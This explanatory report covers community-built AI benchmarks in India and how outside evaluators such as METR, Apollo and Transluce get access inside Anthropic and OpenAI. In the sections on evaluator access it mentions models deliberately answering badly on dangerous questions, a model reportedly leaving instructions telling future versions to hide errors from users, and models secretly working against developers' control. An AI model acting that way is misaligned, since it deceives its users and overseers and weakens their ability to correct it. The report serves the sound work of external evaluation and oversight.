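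### How Samiksha collects questions and judgements

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to involve the public in decisions about AI, built Samiksha with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people from low-income communities for digital work such as recording speech or translating. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the partners' first trial of the method, on health questions in the summer of 2025. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) reports the full study.

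1. Researchers interview civil society organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Half of the 14 organisations in the full study already ran chatbots of their own.
2. The researchers sort the notes into eight themes for each field, such as maternal health, loans, or property and inheritance, and add a category for everything else.
3. Karya's data workers, all native speakers, write questions that they would really put to an expert or a chatbot. Language experts reject any that are vague, sound like an exam or contain personal details.
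4. Each model answers every question in the same language, in 400 words or fewer.
5. Data workers judge the answers, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs.
6. Specialists from civil society organisations discuss a small selection of the answers in workshops.
7. Other language models score the answers too, so that the researchers can see whether software could replace the human judges.

| | Health pilot | Full study |
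|---|---|---|
| Fields | Health | Health, law, education, finance |
| Languages | 3 | 11, including Indian English |
| Civil society organisations interviewed | 5 | 14 |
| Questions used to test models | 810 | 23,785 |
| Models judged by people | 3 | 14 |

A month before the launch, the Collective Intelligence Project reported more than 25,000 queries, 11 languages, six domains and over 100,000 human judgements. Bhat and colleagues count about 150,000 judgements and only four domains. They list the domains and give exact counts, so their figures are probably better to quote.

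The "community" in the pilot was also a narrow group. The 15 people who wrote its questions were aged 19 to 36, 14 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They are a reasonable stand-in for India's current chatbot users, but a much worse one for an elderly farmer who can't read and is about to get a voice assistant. The researchers' examples also influenced the questions. For instance, one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

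Google's Amplify Initiative turned to experts instead. According to Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI*, 155 experts helped write more than 8,000 queries in seven African languages, working with Makerere University in Uganda. Experts are more likely to think of urgent cases. Hamna and colleagues found that questions their data workers made up tended to be less urgent than those people actually ask. But an expert may phrase a question far more clearly than a frightened parent would. A nonprofit with the budget for both should probably combine expert-written questions with real ones.

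### What the judges found

In the full study, judges of single answers scored them from 1 to 3 on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. For content and language, an answer gets 3 if the judge ticks no problems, 2 for one problem and 1 for two or more. For trustworthiness, it gets 3 if the judge would rely on it completely, 2 if they would check it first and 1 if they would want an expert. For example, an answer that is too long and partly off the subject (1), well written (3), something the judge would check first (2) and only partly aware of local conditions (2) averages 2.

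People seem to be fairly lenient towards an answer they see on its own. The average was 2.57, which sounds good, but when judges compared two answers, they called both bad 24% of the time and both good less than 1% of the time.

Model performance varied more by language than by field. Average scores by field ranged only from 2.58 in health to 2.65 in education and finance. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.73 in Assamese and 0.17 in Kannada. Some of the most useful findings came from reading individual answers. Several models answered Bengali speakers as if they were in Bangladesh. One recommended Bangladeshi payment apps to someone asking about an Indian electricity bill, and another cited Bangladeshi labour law. When a Kannada speaker asked what their village clinic offered, the chatbot gave a general description of such clinics that began as if it lived in the village.

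Workshop participants found problems that would be hard to catch with tick boxes. Health specialists objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis may choose those instead. An organisation from Nagaland, in India's north-east, pointed out that chatbots kept recommending technology courses, while many young people there hope to move to a city and work in beauty salons and spas. Finance specialists noticed that the answers assumed access to a bank, though many low-income women borrow informally.

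These are good arguments for involving nonprofits, but they don't show that the high-scoring answers were right. In the pilot, the data workers struggled to judge accuracy, so the full study asked them about trust instead. A fluent answer that gave the wrong dose of a tuberculosis drug could score quite well. The workshops involved 11 specialists from six organisations and mostly used English examples. For medicine and law, a developer would need many more expert judgements, which cost more than a data worker's.

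Automated judges did not fill this gap. In the pilot, scores from two language models acting as judges correlated moderately with each other (0.40) but hardly at all with people's scores (0.13). In the full study, automated judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, whereas people scoring single answers ranked it last of 14. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that some patterns in its writing raise its scores from automated judges but not from people.

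That may be part of it, but people who compared answers side by side put GPT-5 second. So human judges also disagreed with each other, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon. A judge rating one answer can take off a point for length, while a judge comparing two may well prefer the more complete one. Anyone who commissions a test like this should decide beforehand which of the two questions matters more to users, or the developer can pick the more flattering ranking.

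### Anthropic's tests in India

When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in early 2026, it announced that it was building tests with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project for locally relevant tasks in fields such as farming and law. The tests draw on experts from Indian nonprofits, including Digital Green, which provides digital advice to small farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts. Anthropic had already spent six months collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, because its models still performed better in English. It plans to use the results to improve future models and to publish the tests.

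This brings the work closer to people who can act on it, because Anthropic's engineers can change the next model, while Samiksha's researchers can publish a ranking and hope that developers read it. The new tests also cover farming, which employs nearly half of India's workers and wasn't among the four fields in Samiksha's full study.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the nonprofits are paid, who owns the questions, or what Anthropic will do if Claude does badly. The intention to publish is welcome, but partners can't hold the company to it without a date or a licence.

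### When the partner is also a customer

On the day of that announcement, Adalat AI launched a national WhatsApp helpline that runs on Claude. It gives people updates on their court cases and translates and summarises legal documents. So one of the organisations helping to test Claude on law also depends on it to serve the public. Anthropic has a page about the nonprofit, *Adalat AI*, on the Claude website.

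Adalat AI will see mistakes that no benchmark writer would think of, and has a strong reason to want them fixed. It would also benefit from a fair comparison of several companies' models, since it could switch to a better one. But it has less reason to publicise what it finds. A headline about Claude misreading Indian court orders would embarrass Anthropic and frighten the helpline's users. Any free or discounted use of the model adds to the problem, much as free tokens do for METR.

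The customer's own needs can also narrow the test. A helpline that mostly gives out hearing dates will propose questions about hearing dates. A woman with a violent husband needs different help, and she may never contact that helpline. One solution is for the nonprofit to contribute questions from its service while an organisation that doesn't use the model chooses the final set and marks the answers.

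Karya is in a different position because developers are its clients. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) lists Microsoft Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its partners. On its website, Karya offers both data collection and evaluations. As with Scale AI's leaderboards, a model trained on the supplier's data may do unusually well on the supplier's tests. Karya could guard against this by using separate groups of workers for data collection and evaluation, and telling buyers that it does. It could also publish which developers have bought data in the languages and fields a test covers.

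### Paying the people who know the field

Samiksha paid its data workers but not the civil society organisations that told it what to ask. In the pilot, a worker earned 10 rupees for writing or adapting a question and 20 rupees for judging an answer. The organisations gave interviews for free in both the pilot and the full study.

For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from community organisations who had worked with AI teams on 14 projects. One organisation had measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model. Another had gone through costly ethical approvals to collect data on malnourished children. Others cleaned data, corrected the engineers' mistakes or persuaded suspicious families to share a phone number. Most of the projects built tools rather than tests, but building a test requires the same kinds of help.

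Cost can't be the main obstacle. If the full Samiksha study had paid the pilot's rates, its 23,785 questions and 150,000 judgements would have cost about 3.2 million rupees, or roughly $35,000. Paying 14 organisations $100 an hour for five hours each would have added $7,000, raising the wage bill by a fifth. That is very little next to the researchers' salaries, and almost nothing to a developer the size of Microsoft or Anthropic.

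A better argument against payment is that small charities lack time more than money. Hamna and colleagues kept the interviews short for this reason, after finding that the organisations were keen to help but could not manage more intensive work. A fee doesn't immediately provide another nurse. Payment may also make a charity reluctant to criticise, as it may any evaluator. A flat fee, agreed beforehand and unconnected to the results, reduces that reluctance. The lack of time is a reason to pay for a person's time over a year instead of for single meetings, so that the charity can hire someone.

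Hamna and colleagues plan to work out a payment scheme for the organisations as the project grows. Until then, a nonprofit can ask to be paid separately for advice, data preparation, and the staff time needed to answer questions afterwards. Engineers tend to underestimate the work of preparing data because they usually receive it after someone else has cleaned it.

Paying data workers properly also matters. Karya pays well above the Indian minimum wage, and its code of conduct, drawn up with the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, covers fair pay, informed consent and complaints. But the $3.2 million it has paid out since it began comes to about $24 for each of its 134,565 registered workers, so most of them can't be living on this work. A developer shouldn't present a few hours of judging chatbots as a livelihood for a village.

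### Consent and licences

For the pilot, two organisations shared questions that users had typed into their health chatbots. The users had given informed consent, and the researchers removed personal details. Data workers then translated 260 of the questions into each of three languages. The researchers left all of them out of the scored test because questions taken from the middle of a conversation often made little sense alone.

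The researchers reported this openly and hope to use such questions better in future. But it's an example of how little people usually learn about what happens to their data. Someone who asked a chatbot about a difficult pregnancy might have been glad to help test medical software but felt differently about helping to train it, or about a company keeping the question for ten years.

A consent form should therefore ask separately about each likely use: testing a model, training a model, and passing the data to another organisation. It should also explain that people can withdraw their question from a test, but that nobody can easily remove it from a model already trained on it. Removing names doesn't always make a question anonymous. One example question that Samiksha's researchers wrote to guide the data workers is about a gynaecologist who tells the patient's mother everything. If a real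 patient in a small town with one gynaecologist had typed it, her mother and the doctor might well recognise her.

The nonprofit then needs a licence that matches what people agreed to. A non-exclusive licence lets it keep the data and offer it to other developers, researchers or government bodies. Under an exclusive licence, only one company may use the data, as happened with many of Epoch's mathematics problems, even if a charity spent years earning the trust needed to collect it. The licence should also have an end date and limit the developer to the uses in the consent form. A short yearly report on who used the data and for what would take the developer an afternoon, and the nonprofit needs it to tell contributors how their data was used.

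Human judgements need the same protection as test questions, though they are easier to overlook. Bhat and colleagues improved one of their automated judges by showing it cases where two people had agreed, and GPT-5 then dropped from first to sixth in that judge's ranking. A developer could do this once and use the improved judge for years without consulting people again. A nonprofit can ask for a fee each time the developer reuses the judgements, or require a new round of human judging every year to check that the automated judge still agrees with people.

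### Publishing a test without wearing it out

Public release lets other people use the test and check the results. In *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of Indian-language models, Microsoft researchers promised to release all their evaluation material and repeat the exercise regularly. The usual drawback of public release is that developers can then train on the questions.

That matters less here than it did for FrontierMath, because Samiksha has no answer key for a model to memorise. A developer could still train its model to please the judges, but the nonprofits mostly want a model that gets better at realistic questions from Indian patients and borrowers. The main risk is that the model improves only on the test questions, so the score overstates how well it handles others.

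New questions are also cheap. At the pilot's rate, writing 5,000 would cost 50,000 rupees in wages, or less than $600, while a hard mathematics problem can take a specialist days to write. A nonprofit could publish each year's questions after the scored run and write a new set for the next year. Judging costs twice as much per item, and each question needs at least one judgement for every model.

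The questions have to stay private until the scored run, and the simplest way to ensure that is to avoid sending them to a developer. Bhat and colleagues mostly tested models that anyone can download, partly for this reason. The exception was GPT-5, which they used through Microsoft's cloud service. A test that covers the strongest commercial models has to send its questions to an outside company.

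### Whose needs the test serves

Anthropic's announcement describes India as the second-largest market for its chatbot and mentions the tests in the same paragraph as "the businesses that use Claude". Joshi deliberately makes a similar case to developers, arguing that what they learn from work on poverty will also help them sell to companies in places with poor infrastructure and prepare them for local regulation. Her argument is sensible, since a developer that hopes to earn money from Hindi speakers will keep improving its model's Hindi after the charity's grant has run out.

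But markets and needs don't always coincide. Anthropic chose ten of India's most widely spoken languages for its training data. Assamese isn't among them, though it is one of Samiksha's 11 languages and the one where the choice of model made the most difference. Presumably no sales team prioritizes Assamese speakers, people who can't read, or people who share a phone with a relative.

In *What happens when AI labs and social enterprises build together?*, a podcast episode from the development news site Devex, Cheney (2026) asks whether these partnerships reinforce existing inequalities or help to address them. That depends a lot on who chooses the subject. In one project that Lin and colleagues studied, a community organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The funding lasted three months and produced a publication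 about a model that nobody ever put to use.

The interviewees wanted technology teams to ask what an organisation needs before deciding what to build. Only two of the 14 projects led to a tool in real use, and in both the community organisation had started the project and helped to choose the solution. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence for letting nonprofits lead. The interviewees had started seven of the projects, and five of those failed to reach users. If leadership made no difference, both successes would fall among those seven about 23% of the time.

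A more direct reason to give the nonprofit a say is that it knows which groups the test is missing. A workable contract would let the developer choose the languages and topics for half of the test and the nonprofit choose the rest. The developer can then measure performance for Hindi-speaking business customers, and the nonprofit can use its half to cover Assamese or farm labourers. The contract should require the developer to publish the results for each half separately, because a single average would again hide the smaller groups.

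### What the developer does with bad results

A developer that commissions a test has no duty to fix the problems the test reveals. Joshi thinks partnerships should go well beyond free credits. She wants nonprofits to be able to test models continuously, report findings through a formal channel, and agree with the developer on how much risk is acceptable in fragile settings. She also wants developers to share responsibility for the risks, since they describe their technology as experimental.

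Developers can't realistically promise to fix every problem, because engineers often can't predict whether a change in training will fix a fault or what else it will break. Some faults can also be fixed by someone else. Bhat and colleagues point out that the models had no information about where a Bengali speaker lived, so the organisation that runs a chatbot could solve the Bangladesh problem by telling the model that its users are in India. A better model would ask users where they live.

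A developer can reasonably promise to respond to the results within, for example, 90 days of receiving them. The response would list the main failures and state for each one whether the developer plans to act, who else needs to act, or why it won't. The nonprofit could publish the list. This promise would be a small burden for a developer that already meant to use the results, and if the developer refused to sign, the nonprofit would learn something useful about its plans.

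The promise should include a second test to check that the fix worked. Suppose 20% of answers to Bengali questions assume the wrong country, and the developer believes it has cut that to 10%. Samiksha has about 540 questions for each combination of language and field. With that many in each round, the standard error of the change is about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points would be clear and a fall of 5 would probably not be chance. With 50 questions per round, the standard error would be about 7 points, too large to be confident that a 10-point fall was a real improvement.

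A model that passes these tests may still not help anyone. One organisation told Hamna and colleagues that its health chatbot had never caught on because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. Bhat and colleagues recommend combining tests like theirs with studies of real use and of its effects on people's lives. A good score on a community benchmark shows only that people like the model's answers, so a nonprofit should object if a developer advertises it as evidence that the model improves health.

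### Child safety, where the law limits who may test

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about loans in Assamese, but testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children creates such an image if the safeguards fail. In Britain, making one is a crime even if a computer generates it, and the law has had no general exception for research. A well-meaning tester or an employee of the developer who got past the safeguards would therefore have committed a serious offence.

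Testers have had to work around this. They can check whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it can draw children in ordinary scenes. A model that does both can probably combine them. Developers can also compare their training images with lists of known abuse images. But these checks don't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined offender, which is what people most want to know.

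In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests legally. The tests would be subject to conditions meant to keep the material secure and protect the testers. The government named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, as the kind of organisation it had in mind. The foundation's analysts already handle this material lawfully, and it supplies companies with the lists they use to recognise known images.

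Authorisation of this kind should make it easier for a nonprofit to insist on good terms. A developer that dislikes a charity's farming questions can find another charity, but only a few organisations could ever do this testing. However, the Internet Watch Foundation gets most of its income from membership fees paid by internet companies, so the usual questions about who pays an evaluator apply to it too.

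Several of the terms that suit Samiksha would be wrong here. Nobody can publish the test material, and the children in existing abuse images never consented. The fee has to cover psychological support for the testers as well as their time. The case for a duty to respond is also much stronger, because a developer whose model fails has no good reason to release it before fixing the fault.

The British proposal would permit testing but wouldn't require developers to allow it. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but argued that testing should be compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, careful companies are the most likely to ask for a test, and the makers of the worst image generators can decline.

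## Settling what evaluators may see inside the company

A test like Samiksha needs little from a developer, but a nonprofit that wants to know whether an unreleased model is dangerous, or whether the company is handling it carefully, has to negotiate for access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Better access mainly prevents false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability. It can also prevent false positives, since evaluators with more time can rerun a test with a suspicious result before they report a danger. But each deeper level of access also creates a new risk for the developer.

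### From the public product to the people who built it

An evaluator who has only the public product is testing the model and its safeguards together. If the product won't explain how to grow a virus, the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer. The evaluator could therefore wrongly report that the model is harmless. Limits on the number of questions can also make the sample too small to support a conclusion. Public access exposes the developer to no more risk than it takes with any customer. However, a warning after launch is too late to prevent the first harm, and the developer decides who gets access before then. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

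Access to an unreleased model lets the evaluator warn the developer while it can still delay the launch. It is most useful if the developer also provides a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, and lets the evaluator switch off the filters. The evaluator can then tell whether the model lacks an ability or is only refusing to use it. The risk is that a dishonest evaluator, or someone who hacked an honest one, would have a model that wouldn't refuse to help with a cyberattack.

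Evaluators also need time with the model. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less, so they find only the obvious weaknesses. Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release something quite different from the version being tested.

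Models usually work through a hard question in writing, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it might show an evaluator that a model recognised a dangerous question and deliberately answered badly, when the score alone would have suggested that it lacked the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues consider the chain of thought fairly safe to share, though a competitor could presumably train its own model on leaked reasoning. The text isn't a complete record of why a model did something, so finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than finding something incriminating.

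Sometimes the evaluator needs numbers from inside the model. If a model agrees to a harmful request one time in 10,000, an evaluator who makes the request 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it agree even once. But if the developer shares the probability the model gives to each possible next word, the evaluator can estimate the rate from a single query, at least when agreement depends on only a word or two. Deeper access lets evaluators examine and alter the model's internal activity, which can uncover abilities that no question would reveal. However, someone with the probabilities could also work out the model's size and parts of its design, and someone with full access might reconstruct some of the model itself. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

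Training records, including *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved partway through training), help evaluators avoid judging a model only by its final form. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that told its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A finished model might no longer do this where an evaluator could see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Training data shows evaluators which dangerous subjects the model was trained on, and therefore where to test it most closely. Disclosing this data may hurt the developer most, since a competitor could copy its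 methods for choosing and cleaning data.

An evaluator who can see internal documents doesn't have to rely on a summary that may flatter the company. For example, a company might publish only the results from tests with its safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone got past them. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

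METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much access to internal documents can matter. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, looked at other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how fast AI development was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that second judgement.

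The developer's worry about sharing documents is reasonable, because some describe weaknesses in its safeguards or contain details about dangerous pathogens. A yes-or-no attestation would reveal less. OpenAI gave METR one, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The evaluator can't check an attestation, but a false one would at least be a clear lie.

Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. In a private interview, an employee can mention a test the team dropped or an objection a manager overruled. An evaluator who never hears these things may mistake a tidy record for a careful process. Charnock and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for staff interviews, perhaps because they wrote about testing a model's dangerous abilities. For judging how a company behaves, interviews may be the most valuable kind of access, but they take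 up employees' time and expose the developer to leaks and embarrassment.

### How much access developers think is appropriate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' view. Outside assessors can check how a company ran its own tests, try to overturn its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. These jobs need different kinds of access. Repeating a company's test requires the exact questions, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, while an expert who designs a virology test may need none of these.

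The developers want to set the timing and depth of each assessment according to the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. They see outside assessment as an addition to their own testing, not a replacement. They also warn that repeating an assessment exactly may be impossible when it would reveal trade secrets or require systems that the company can't safely share.

Matching access to the question makes sense, and Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar, with basic access for a minor update, deeper access for a model that is much more capable than the last one, and the deepest when a release decision depends on the result. The weakness is that the developer's own tests determine how risky a model seems. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, so a model whose danger the company has overlooked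 would get the lightest outside check. A contract could correct for this by giving the evaluator deep access to, for example, one release in five, chosen at random whatever the expected risk.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second get more information, and those in the third get access like an employee's. Evaluators in the second and third tiers may publish without approval.

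METR's six-person team is so far the only one in the third tier. Besides customer data, it can't see legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network), according to NDTV. Not seeing the architecture seems a small loss for evaluators studying how a model behaves. Legal privilege could matter more, because companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation after a serious incident, and the frankest account of what went wrong may then be privileged. An evaluator could ask the company to agree in advance that the basic facts of any incident, such as what happened, when, and who knew, won't be treated as privileged.

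Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is unusual, and it may be more useful than the laptops.

Dario Amodei had promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture a few days later, it said such access should let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. METR's terms come close to this, but the arrangement is voluntary, so it will be permanent only if Anthropic continues to want it. The other evaluators have much less access, and even Accenture isn't in the top tier.

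SecureBio is in the first tier. It had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic would consider giving it wider access after it finishes reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Starting small is a sensible way to build trust with an organisation that will handle secrets. It also means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to promote it. In the softening model, that promotion is part of V, the future work an evaluator could lose by being candid. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by publishing its promotion criteria beforehand and basing them on things unrelated to the findings, such as security and expertise.

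### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. Instead, the agreements of 16 November give each of four organisations a defined task and the access OpenAI considers necessary for it.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
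| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI decides on every request for more |
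| Goodfire | Use its tools to study what happens inside models during training | Work inside OpenAI with its researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI |

METR can decide what to look for, and how, within the one run it studies of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results as it tries things. It had proposed a much broader survey of misbehavior and had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. The narrower scope matters less because the run is the largest, an obvious choice that OpenAI is very unlikely to have picked to look good. METR and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment of the company's internal monitoring, but they haven't yet agreed on its scope.

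Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim is the hardest to establish under these terms. If Apollo sees records from selected models and periods, a clean result covers only those, but readers could easily take it to cover the whole company. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these terms "scoped rules of access" and describes Apollo's right to explain them publicly as essential.

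Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the plainest comparison of the pilot with Altman's promise, describing Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But Transluce has negotiated a good way to handle refusals. It can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often. Transluce can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go straight to the committee.

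Zvi Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the choice of partners, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this check an embedded evaluator's main job. The closest is a follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, in which Transluce would examine how test results influence decisions to release a model. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with longer engagements to come, so part of its defence is that people are judging it too early.

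Mikita Balesni, who was leaving OpenAI at the time, watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and reported that nobody had a good answer.

### Protecting what evaluators learn

Developers fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the talks that led to these agreements covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

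The second idea is reasonable for individuals but would do a lot of damage if it applied to whole organisations. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having employees watch the evaluators would also protect secrets, but employees are unlikely to criticise their manager to an evaluator while a colleague takes notes.

METR already has rules meant to make such measures unnecessary. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model may see its output. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everybody knows which model they mean, and call its developer the "playful-panda lab". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also logs and reviews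 slips and near misses.

Some of the mistakes on METR's list are easy to make. An employee might put a developer's name in a calendar entry that then appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Someone who truthfully denies having access to one model may reveal something about other models by later declining to comment on them. METR also warns employees about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

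*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six embedded evaluators at Anthropic are also walled off from their METR colleagues. This should reassure a developer whose competitor METR also evaluates. But the six can't freely ask the rest of METR for help, and colleagues who haven't seen the evidence can't check their reasoning. A small second team with the same clearance could review the work before publication, though METR would have to find people for it.

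Confidentiality can also leave the public misinformed. METR tells its staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information, so they may have to keep quiet when a company exaggerates in an interview, even if they have seen data that contradict it. This seems a reasonable condition of access as long as evaluators can eventually correct the claim in the official report.

Attackers can get in even when the rules are good. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR concluded that the attackers got no sensitive information, treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security (METR 2026). A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the material on its own laptops and servers, as Anthropic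 does with METR's embedded team. The evaluator then depends on the developer's equipment and should assume that the company can see which files it opens.

### Whether employees will speak freely

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and objected that talking to METR was the job. All three had been closely involved with METR's report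 on the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company needs rules about secrets, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, employees can lose their jobs for doing their work in a way that somebody later disapproves of.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. They know that three colleagues who worked with an outside evaluator lost their jobs, and they probably don't know exactly what was allowed. A cautious employee would tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

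OpenAI controls which employees Apollo may speak to, so those it authorises at least know that the conversation is allowed. Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through the company, and it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish what employees told it.

It matters a lot who selects the employees for interviews. Suppose that five of the 100 people who worked on a model know about a serious problem. If the evaluator interviews 15 of the 100 at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is 56%. If each of the five has a 50% chance of staying quiet out of fear, the chance of hearing about the problem falls to about a third. If the company chooses the 15, it can exclude all five. A manager who picks the most experienced and articulate people may produce much the same result unintentionally.

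An agreement could authorise everyone who worked on the model to speak with the evaluator, and let the evaluator choose interviewees from the full list. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews. Employees also need a written promise that the company won't punish them for anything they tell the evaluator in good faith, with a short list of subjects that stay off limits, such as customer data. Anthropic has helpfully encouraged its employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, but those who have followed the news from OpenAI may still want written protection.

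Evaluators should also interview some former employees. They no longer have a job to lose, but they may still own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements, and some will be angry. Evaluators can compare their accounts with those of current staff and use any disagreement to decide which documents to request next.

### Can six people examine a whole company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team at Anthropic is far too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. Employee-level access also gives the six people an employee's volume of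 documents, so they could spend most of their time keeping up and miss problems in the parts they never reach.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best evidence on the other side. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. That was enough to establish that the company's public report had understated the acceleration, partly because the team investigated one subject and had good data about it. But its estimate that the speed had doubled was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. More staff might not have narrowed this range much, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of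 the evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

A small team can also learn a lot from a random sample. If 1% of a company's records show staff ignoring a safety rule, an evaluator who reads 300 records chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The odds are about the same whether the company has ten thousand records or ten million. But the sample must be drawn from a complete list, which an evaluator with access only to agreed models and periods doesn't have. Six people with the full list would probably learn more about everyday conduct than 60 people with a selection of records.

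Sampling is a poor way to find something that happened only once. If one record in 10,000 reveals a problem, the evaluator needs about 30,000 records for the same 95% chance of finding it. Six people can't read that many carefully, and the Hugging Face investigators found AI agents an unreliable substitute. Better sources for rare events are the company's incident list and employees willing to mention incidents that aren't on it.

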